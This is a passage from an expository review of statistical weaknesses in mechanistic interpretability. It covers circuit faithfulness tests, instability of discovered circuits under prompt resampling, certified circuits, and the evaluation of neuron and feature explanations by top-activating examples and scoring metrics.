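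The prompts on which the circuit fails look ordinary. In one matched pair, Stephen and Jacob had fun at a house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The model continued with "Stephen", but the circuit confidently repeated "Jacob". With free pairing, the worst case was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", where the circuit's first choice was "them". Six of the ten worst prompts with free pairing involved a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involved a basketball. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit again did especially badly on kisses and necklaces. They suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The dataset has only eight objects, so this test doesn't show how the circuit would handle others.

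For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement prompt, which made the circuit predict "file", a parameter that the function usually didn't have. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases with free pairing, its top prediction matched the model's. Its largest divergences were predictable, because only five endings are possible after 1694, while the replacement, a year ending in 01, allows almost all of them.

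Bad failures are rare in the matched test. For the indirect-object circuit, 99 percent of pairs had a divergence below about 2.5, and 99.9 percent below about 3.9. A small test set would probably miss the worst failures. With 59 independent prompts, the worst result has a 95 percent chance of being at least as bad as the true 95th percentile, since $1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$. The paper's method requires about 1,050 prompts for a reasonably tight upper bound on the 99th percentile at the same confidence, and about 31,000 for a bound on the 99.9th percentile at 99.9 percent confidence.

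### Formal tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict tests.

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score above the full model as below it. The tolerance was 10 percentage points on either side of 50.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
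- Minimality: removing any one connection should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled into tiny transformers and four discovered in trained ones. One of the discovered circuits, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
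|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test is a strange measure of quality. A circuit that scored 1 percent below the model on every prompt would fail it completely, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half would pass. Failing this test alone is weak evidence of how far a circuit is from the model. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests pass a circuit that should fail.

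All four discovered circuits did well on two more lenient tests, which compare each circuit with random ones. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, and removing any of the four did more damage than removing an equally large random set from the rest of the model. So these circuits contain important parts of the model, but they also include parts they don't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 percent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The greater-than circuit was thus the most dependable of the three in the search for bad prompts, and also had the largest share of unneeded connections.

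### Connections that nobody selected

The gap between testing heads and testing connections can be much larger than it was for the indirect-object circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied a copying task in five open Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and the model has to supply the next word in the sequence.

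They scored circuits in two ways. Edge-level scoring keeps only the connections the circuit-finding method selected. Source-level scoring keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection, so a head with 200 outgoing connections keeps all 200 even if the method selected only three. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies score by component, as source-level scoring does.

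The comparison used the connections that the method selected under all five of the study's conditions, which differed in how common the words were. In the largest model, this shared core was right on about 12 percent of prompts with edge-level scoring. Source-level scoring raised accuracy by 85 percentage points in that model and by 22 in the smallest.

The 85-point difference can't simply be subtracted from other published scores, because the core is only part of each circuit. The complete circuits did well even with edge-level scoring, at about 88 percent accuracy in the largest model. The difference shows how much of a computation can run through connections that no one selected. The looser test made the circuit look more faithful both here and in the study by Miller and colleagues. Their scores were higher when they tested connections, but they rose past 100 percent, away from the model's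 behaviour.

### Pruning that builds a new mechanism

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tried to simplify circuits by training models in which most weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and pruning the model for a task leaves a small circuit that people can read. A post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then checked whether these circuits compute what the original model computes.

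One negative control used a task the model had no reason to have learned. The circuit had to output "is" after a sentence beginning "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after the same sentence about a girl. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. The larger size is somewhat reassuring, but if pruning can find a circuit for a nonsense task, the circuit it finds for a real task may not be the mechanism the model uses.

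The circuits for sensible tasks had similar problems. In the original model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to determine the pronoun. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but the circuit still worked because it kept only nodes that respond to names. Another node responded to male names in the original model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit.

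In the clearest example, the prompts used for pruning had the form "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and the two people were always of opposite genders. A circuit can succeed on these prompts by matching the pronoun to the first name, which is correct, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender, which is a shortcut. The two rules give different answers only when the prompt has two boys or two girls, so adding more prompts from the original template would not show which rule a circuit uses. The original model was right on 89 percent of the opposite-gender prompts and 81 percent of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on the shortcut. Of the 100 pruning runs the post reports, 77 produced circuits with a good score, but many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on same-gender prompts because they had only the shortcut.

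The original work replaced ablated nodes with averages, but these results come from a reimplementation that used zeros because they gave smaller circuits. According to the post, averages might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The post attributes the problem to the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. One reply suggests a stricter procedure in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit can't depend on errors that happen to cancel out. Other methods can also match a model's behaviour without matching its mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model with a known mechanism, another circuit-tracing tool could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of single-step ones.

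### Which claims the template defence saves

Researchers who publish a circuit can answer much of this criticism if they claimed only to describe one model's average behaviour on one family of sentences. Failures on other sentences don't refute that claim, and neither does a poor score on the worst of a million pairs. Pairing prompts freely is also a harsher test than the one that produced the circuits, because it changes the place and the object as well as the names.

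This defence works well for the claim that the parts in the greater-than circuit are enough to do the task, since even the worst divergence on matched pairs was small, at 0.60. It doesn't support the claim that all the circuit's connections are needed. A low score under resampling doesn't contradict the work on the sports circuit either, because the researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls a fact and never claimed to have the whole circuit.

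For the indirect-object circuit, the defence supports the 87 percent figure as an average over 15 templates with one kind of ablation. It also fits the tone of the paper, which says that the circuit does most of the task and reports its own failures. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the model handles every such sentence this way, because the example with Stephen, Jacob and the necklace uses the same kind of template and a matched pair. It doesn't support the diagram of connections either, which overshot on the original task. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that free pairing is also a fair test of the explanation, because if the model only finds names and discards the repeated one, a different object in the replacement prompt shouldn't matter.

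The docstring circuit fails on matched pairs from its own narrow format, so it doesn't describe every prompt even if the claim is limited to that format. Limiting the claims about the pruned circuits to opposite-gender prompts would excuse the shortcut, but not the changed attention pattern or the node that switched sides, because both appeared on the template itself. A narrower claim doesn't help some automatically found circuits either. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), 17 of 59 circuits found by one fast method had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the kind of prompt they came from.

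The defence also has a drawback, since a claim about 15 templates is less interesting than one about how a model finds the indirect object. Adding more names to the same templates doesn't make the claim broader. How much staying within a template limits the claim seems to depend on the task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), different templates for subject–verb agreement produced two clearly separate groups of circuits in GPT-2 Small. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an instruction changed a circuit only about as much as drawing new examples did. In one case, the original and reworded circuits had a Jaccard index of 75 percent, compared with 65 to 70 percent for circuits from two halves of the same data.

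## Circuits that change when the prompts are resampled

When researchers apply the same method to the same model and task, using two halves of one dataset, the resulting circuits overlap only partly. Some connections are therefore in each circuit because of the particular prompts in that half. Sampling error affects the circuit itself as well as its score, and researchers can measure this by repeating the discovery on resampled prompts.

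### From prompt scores to a circuit

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate. They start with one prompt $x$, a corrupted version $x'$, and one edge $e$, meaning a connection between two components. The edge's score is

$$S_e(x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $Y$ is a measure of the output, such as a logit difference, and $M_e$ is the signal on the edge. The model reads $x$ in both terms, and only the signal on this one edge changes. The score is exact for that pair of prompts, but a circuit is supposed to describe a whole task. The target is therefore the average score over all the task's prompts, which researchers estimate by averaging over a dataset. They then keep the edges whose averages are large enough.

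Changing a few prompts shifts the averages only slightly, but it can push an edge across the threshold. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.20:

| Edge | Average, first sample | Average, second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (kept) | 0.87 (kept) |
| B | 0.22 (kept) | 0.18 (dropped) |
| C | 0.19 (dropped) | 0.21 (kept) |
| D | 0.03 (dropped) | 0.02 (dropped) |

No average moved by more than 0.04, but the circuit changed from edges A and B to edges A and C. The two circuits share one of three distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.33.

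Suppose B's true average is 0.22 and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.22. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.022 and B falls below the threshold about 18 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts, it does so about 0.2 percent of the time. But an edge whose true average is exactly at the threshold falls below it about half the time, however many prompts are used. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, so some are likely to be very close to the threshold.

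Ties at the threshold can have the opposite effect, making circuits look more alike than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared the top ten attention heads in circuits from two models. The overlap was high when they broke ties between heads with a fixed rule, but fell sharply when they broke them at random.

### How much the scores and circuits vary

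Measuring edge scores exactly takes two model runs per edge for each prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for 100 prompts in GPT-2 Small. Méloux and colleagues did this only for GPT-2 Small, on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks. An edge's scores typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean. Some of this variation is real, since an edge can matter more for some prompts than for others.

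Most researchers use a fast approximation that multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the gradient of the output. With this method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Doubling the standard deviation from half the mean to the full mean quadruples the number of prompts needed for the same relative precision.

Better approximations can remove some of this noise. A common refinement moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and gives the gradient at each step equal weight. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* instead weights each step by how much the edge's signal changes during that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts each, the resulting circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the older method's circuits did, with similar faithfulness.

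Méloux and colleagues tested how the variation affects whole circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The tasks were indirect objects, greater-than and subject–verb agreement, and the main results cover eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For each combination, they made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. A bootstrap dataset of the same size as the original repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 percent of the original prompts. They ran the full discovery procedure on each dataset and compared every pair of circuits, then did the same with fresh datasets and with paraphrased prompts.

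The paraphrase test leaves out subject–verb agreement, so it covers only five combinations. The last two columns average the paper's results over those five, which are the only ones with all three tests. "Circuit error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed | Jaccard index, as published | Jaccard index, same five | Circuit error, same five |
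|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Fresh dataset | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one of their eight combinations, subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, meets this standard. It scores a perfect 1.00, but its circuit has only one edge with the default settings.

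The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. If two seven-edge circuits differ in one edge, they share six of eight distinct edges, which gives 0.75 and fails. Two 20-edge circuits can differ in two edges and still pass, because they share 18 of 22. The indirect-object circuits in both Llama models have seven edges at the default settings.

Several of the unstable circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. In the bootstrap test, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66 to 69 percent of indirect-object prompts and on 75 to 80 percent of agreement prompts. Researchers would have good reason to reject such circuits even if they were stable. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small is a better test because its error was only 11 percent. Its average overlap was 0.67, still well below the threshold.

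### Why resampling changed circuits more than rewording did

Resampling the prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did, which is surprising. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the kind of prompt. The paraphrase result may also have another explanation. If every reworded dataset contains the same underlying examples, they all share the same sampling noise, and most of it cancels out when we compare their circuits.

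Circuits from the fresh datasets overlapped far more than the bootstrap circuits did, which neither explanation accounts for well. Statisticians use the bootstrap to estimate sampling error because averages from bootstrap samples vary about as much as averages from fresh datasets of the same size. Fresh datasets should therefore give circuits that overlap about as much as the bootstrap circuits, or less if the new prompts also differ in kind.

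The fresh datasets probably differed from the original data in some other way. They may have been larger, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. The circuit errors also suggest a difference. For indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 65 percent with the default settings, 66 percent on bootstrap samples and 15 percent on fresh datasets. Redrawing prompts of the same kind is unlikely to cut the error by three quarters.

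The published comparison therefore doesn't show that wording matters less than sampling. Testing that would require using the same number of prompts from the same source in all three tests. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* gives a reason to doubt that wording matters less, because circuits from its two groups of agreement templates shared almost no edges. A circuit averaged over many templates could look stable under rewording even if the model handles the templates differently.

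### Different edges with the same performance

Two circuits can have different edges and still work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on the copying task they had used to compare edge-level and source-level scoring. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the Pythia models' training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Five models, five conditions and three independent draws of prompts gave 75 circuits, each found on 1,050 prompts.

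Circuits from two draws from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.80 in the smallest model but only 0.39 in the largest. For circuits from different bands, the averages were 0.76 and 0.37. In the largest model, two circuits for rare words would therefore differ almost as much as a circuit for rare words and a circuit for common words. A researcher who found only one circuit for each type of word might take the low overlap as evidence that the model uses two mechanisms.

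The circuits varied much less in how well they worked:

- When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on prompts from another draw of the same band, it kept between 99.0 and 101.7 percent of its accuracy.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' performance.
- Edges found in only one band helped on the other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. By a separate measure of importance, 59 to 84 percent of these edges ranked beyond the cut-off, so most were marginal choices, like B and C in the toy table.

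Circuits from different word-frequency bands are not quite interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were 92 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits found on more common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges.

They also checked whether their tests could detect two mechanisms if a model had them. They trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for different rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated draws of the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can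 therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms.

The tests could easily miss a small own-band advantage, because they had 80 percent power only for advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Band-specific edges did help their own band more in all five models, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced ablated signals with zeros, but that also pushed the three larger models close to zero accuracy, where a difference would be hard to see. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, only one of the five models showed a statistically significant own-band advantage, of 1.9 points. Any specialisation by word frequency therefore seems to be slight, but the study can't rule it out.

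### Different analysts with different settings

Two careful researchers with the same prompts might still choose different settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. The combinations differed in edge score, ablation method, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt wording and prompt sample. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends mainly on a few components in the late layers.

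Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 percent of the time. About 48 percent of the circuits pointed to early layers and 44 percent to late ones. Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers in their statements, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed. Pairs of random circuits disagreed 38 percent of the time, so the discovered circuits carry some information about where the behaviour is located, but not much.

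The 27 percent is an average over very different cases. In a nearly identical comparison, circuits of 5,000 or more edges all produced the same statement, so no pairs disagreed. Among circuits of 10 to 2,000 edges, which are small enough to be informative, 34 to 58 percent of pairs disagreed.

Agreeing on one evaluation metric would reduce the overall disagreement from 73 to 59 percent, while agreeing on one sample of prompts would leave it at 73. A shared set of prompts would therefore do little by itself to make analysts agree. These figures are consistent with the bootstrap results, because all the other settings still varied in this comparison.

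Mahale also disputes that circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, hardly more than their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. However, a third of these circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time, so little agreement is expected among them. The largest circuits were about 95 percent accurate and agreed on 92 percent of prompts. Kappa was low for them too because their few errors fell on different prompts.

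Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and studied circuits that mostly worked, while Mahale varied the method and included many that didn't. Both results can be right, though Mahale's covers only one model and one task.

### What instability does to a claim

Instability most weakens the claim that a circuit is *the* mechanism, and any claim that one edge belongs in it while a similar edge doesn't. It also makes low overlap between the circuits of two models, or for two languages, hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how much the circuits overlap across repeated samples of prompts within each model or language.

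A circuit can be sufficient for the task even if resampling the prompts produces a different one. In the toy example, A and B may be enough to produce the behaviour, and so may A and C. But each circuit has to pass its own faithfulness test, and many of the Llama circuits would have failed.

Some practical uses of circuits also work when the circuits are unstable. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors by averaging the directions of the SAE features in a circuit. In a check that used only two draws of examples, the resulting circuits had Jaccard indices of 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. The steering vectors were still nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90 (1 means the same direction), and they had nearly the same effect on behaviour.

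A researcher can also limit the claim to edges that recur across circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 330 greater-than circuits in GPT-2 Small while varying both data and settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and just seven appeared in more than 80 percent of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend finding at least three circuits on independent draws and keeping the edges that most of them share.

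### Certified Circuits

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn this kind of voting into a formal guarantee. Their procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p$, finds a circuit on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component if a statistical test shows that more than a share $\tau$ of random deletions would select it, and rejects it if more than that share would leave it out. Otherwise it abstains, which also keeps the component out of the final circuit.

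The guarantee rests on a simple argument. Suppose someone changes $r$ examples. A run is unaffected if it deletes all of them, which happens with probability $p^r$, so the edits can change a component's share of the vote by at most $1 - p^r$. The component keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, which gives

$$r \leq \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p}$$

The settings for image classifiers were $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit to a set of 50 images. With $p = 0.99$, it covers 59 edits. For the three language tasks, which used GPT-2 Small, it covered 8 to 59 edits.

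According to the theorem, the certified circuit stays exactly the same, but the proof shows only that no certified component loses its majority. In the image example, one edit could lower a component's share from 95 to 55 percent, which is still a majority, but the procedure would abstain and leave the component out.

The certified circuits were smaller, reaching perfect accuracy on held-out indirect-object prompts with 13 percent of the model's edges, while the ordinary method needed 30 percent. On a harder version with distracting clauses, certification raised accuracy from 85 to 91 percent. That gain is less convincing, because Anani and colleagues tested on 100 prompts and reported the best of nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$.

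High deletion rates also leave little data for each run. The language datasets had 100 training prompts, so deleting 99 percent leaves an average of one prompt per run. Even 59 edits would change a dataset less than a fresh draw, which would replace all 100 prompts. The guarantee also can't be used to detect a problem that all the prompts share, such as reliance on a single template.

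## Neuron and feature explanations tested on selected examples

To write a verbal explanation of a neuron or feature, researchers usually find the passages on which it is most active, rather than sampling passages at random, and describe what those passages have in common. The explanation therefore covers only how the neuron or feature behaves when it is most active.

### One neuron with three meanings

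Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran four collections of sentences through BERT, a language model from 2018, and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels had characters pulling things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the explanation it suggested.

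To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences for neurons, 27 of 33 sets of top sentences for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and only 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals. Wilson intervals would be about 61 to 91 percent for the neurons and 5 to 31 percent for the random sentences, so top sentences clearly share patterns. But top sentences were no more likely to show a pattern for neurons than for random directions, so a pattern is poor evidence that a neuron stands for something.

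Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of activation space, and within a region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together too, so they resemble each other. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Some directions kept a meaning across collections, but identifying them requires testing on more than one collection.

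More recent features seem to transfer better, though not perfectly. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an SAE on the activations of a model that searches medical documents. They wrote explanations mainly from the five documents and five queries that activated each feature most, all from one collection. A language model then used the explanations to predict which features would be active on new texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.44 in the original collection and between 0.23 and 0.33 in five others. All six collections are medical or biological, so the shift is milder than the one from Quora to novels. Five medical experts did much better, getting 27 of 30 passages right, but they were tested on features drawn from the 60 with the highest scores.

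### The explain-and-score pipeline

Nobody can read the top passages for millions of features, so researchers have automated the work. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) introduced simulation scoring and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. One language model explained each neuron from its most activating passages, and another, the simulator, used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on test passages.

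This procedure selects text at three points. The collection of text limits which patterns can appear. The explaining model receives no passages with weak or moderate activation. The test passages are often top-activating passages again, mixed with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that top passages are included because most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample of text contains few activations to predict. Scores on random text alone were also much lower.

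OpenAI was fairly careful in interpreting the scores. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said only that each accounted for most of its neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

### Five random passages

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed how little a high score guarantees. The score used ten passages per neuron, five of them top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but the explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the explanation fits them. Only a random passage with "2001" in it can reveal the mistake. If a share $q$ of all passages contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

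$$1 - (1-q)^5$$

For $q = 0.01$, this is about 0.049, so an explanation that is half wrong still looks perfect about 95 percent of the time. One passage in a hundred is a generous guess for how often a particular year appears. If it is one in ten thousand, the chance of catching the mistake drops to 0.05 percent.

Adding random passages is a slow way to find the mistake, because it takes 299 of them, as it does for any error that affects 1 percent of inputs. Testing passages that should activate the neuron if the explanation is right requires far fewer. If half of those passages contain "2001", testing five reveals the mistake 97 percent of the time.

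Huang and colleagues tested 300 explanations with scores of at least 0.8. A language model listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. The neurons were active on 64 percent of these (the precision). The researchers also searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neurons, and the explanations covered 50 percent of them (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. One neuron that supposedly detected days of the week responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

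Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real explanations did contain information. Within the group of 300, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, but all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would weaken any correlation. The sentences written by a language model may also differ from the text on which these neurons usually respond.

### Top passages or the whole range

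GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and most explanations now describe SAE features rather than neurons. Some researchers have also changed how they choose examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations written from the passages that activate a feature most strongly with ones written from passages across the whole range of activation. Both kinds were scored on 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 non-activating ones.

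Explanations written from top passages were more specific and better at ruling out non-activating text, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Paulo and colleagues point out that scoring on top passages alone would have hidden these misses. Sampling the whole activation range, however, sometimes produces explanations too broad to be informative. For a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, gives "the word stop" as an explanation that is too broad and "stop after don't" as one that is too narrow.

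Published explanations contain errors of this kind. *SAEExplainer* (2026) looked at a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website of features and explanations, described as responding to third-person singular verbs. Passages written to fit that description didn't activate it. Its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper uses this case to promote a rival method, so the case doesn't show how often such errors occur. In general, the choice of examples seems to matter a great deal. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the text collection, the sample of passages, the explaining model and the wording of its prompt together affected scores more than the design of the SAE did.

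### Scores that don't notice a wrong explanation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked whether the scoring formulas can distinguish good explanations from bad ones. Their motivating example has six pictures (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a neuron that is active on the three pets. The last column of the table gives the Jaccard index between the pictures that fit the explanation and those that activate the neuron.

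| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The overly broad explanation "animal" has perfect recall, while "dog" has perfect precision. People who judge an explanation only by top-activating inputs are measuring recall, so they can't penalize an explanation for being too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. They took explanations known to fit a neuron and recorded which inputs each one covered. The missing-labels test removes half of those inputs at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the explanation covers twice as many, as if it were too broad. A metric passes if its score drops for more than 90 percent of neurons in each test. Only five of the 18 metrics clearly passed both tests: ordinary correlation, cosine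 similarity, F1, the Jaccard index and the area under the precision–recall curve.

AUROC, the usual score for detection, failed the extra-labels test because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 passages, and its explanation covers those 10 plus 10 inactive ones. The Jaccard index drops from 1 to 0.5. But the explanation still excludes 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive passages, so AUROC drops only from 1 to 0.9995. One remedy is to choose inactive passages that are likely to cause mistakes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this by including passages on which a similar feature is active. It also draws activating examples from every quarter of the activation range and uses different articles for explaining and testing.

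The result most relevant to OpenAI's pipeline is that correlation passed both tests on ordinary samples but failed the extra-labels test when half of the inputs were top-activating. In that case, it detected the wrong labels for only about 60 percent of real neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also used neurons whose meaning they already knew to measure how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Correlation scored 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.66 with the mixture of top-activating and random inputs. Some of that gap may come from sample size, since the mixture contained only 50 inputs. Passing the tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a metric is good.

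### Importance sampling

Testing an explanation on all inputs is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and two colleagues estimate that having three people label every picture in a test collection would cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample is cheaper to label but may contain no pictures of the concept being tested, such as lizards.

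Their solution is importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the chance of drawing picture $x$ in a plain random sample and $q(x)$ is the chance actually used, each picture gets the weight $p(x)/q(x)$. Because

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[h(x)]$$

for any quantity $h$, the weighted average still aims at the average over all pictures.

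For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures probably show a lizard. A random sample of 100 pictures would contain about one of them. The researcher instead draws half of the sample from the likely lizard pictures, which is 50 times their normal rate, and gives each a weight of 1/50. The other half comes from the remaining 9,900 pictures, each with a weight of 1.98. The likely lizard pictures still count for 1 percent of the total, but the estimate for them now comes from 50 pictures instead of one. OpenAI's mixture of top and random passages also oversamples the interesting cases, but it doesn't use weights to correct for this.

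The best pictures to sample are those that contribute most to the correlation, broadly those where the neuron is very active and the concept is present. Nobody knows which pictures contain the concept until people label them, so the method uses guesses from an inexpensive image model. These guesses affect only which pictures people see. Every picture has some chance of being selected, so bad guesses make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

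In a simulation and a small study with paid workers, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer labels than plain random sampling for similar accuracy. The workers were wrong 13 percent of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 1 percent of pictures show a lizard, a single "yes" is right only about 6 percent of the time. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine several answers, starting from a low probability that the concept is present. If that probability is 1 percent, three "yes" answers raise it to 75 percent, but two "yes" answers and one "no" raise it only to 6 percent, even though a majority vote would count the lizard as present. This cut the number of ratings roughly fivefold again, and the planned cost of the full study fell from $108,000 to $720.

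The study with paid workers covered only five neurons in an image model, and the concepts were chosen to be clear. The same approach should work for text if a small language model can supply the guesses, but how much it would save is unknown. "All inputs" means all inputs in one collection, so the method wouldn't have exposed the problem with neuron 221.

### Good scores without the explanation

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that simple rules can do well on the test passages of several public pipelines while ignoring the explanation. The rules use clues from how the software cuts and marks the passages, rather than clues in the wording like those that hypothesis-only classifiers exploited in language inference.

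Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. Many of the stored passages are 17 tokens long, cut so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. In a random sample of 500 features from GPT-2 Small, activation peaked on the ninth token in 91.3 percent of activating passages. The marks in those passages cover the most active tokens, so they nearly always include the ninth, while the marks in non-activating passages almost never do.

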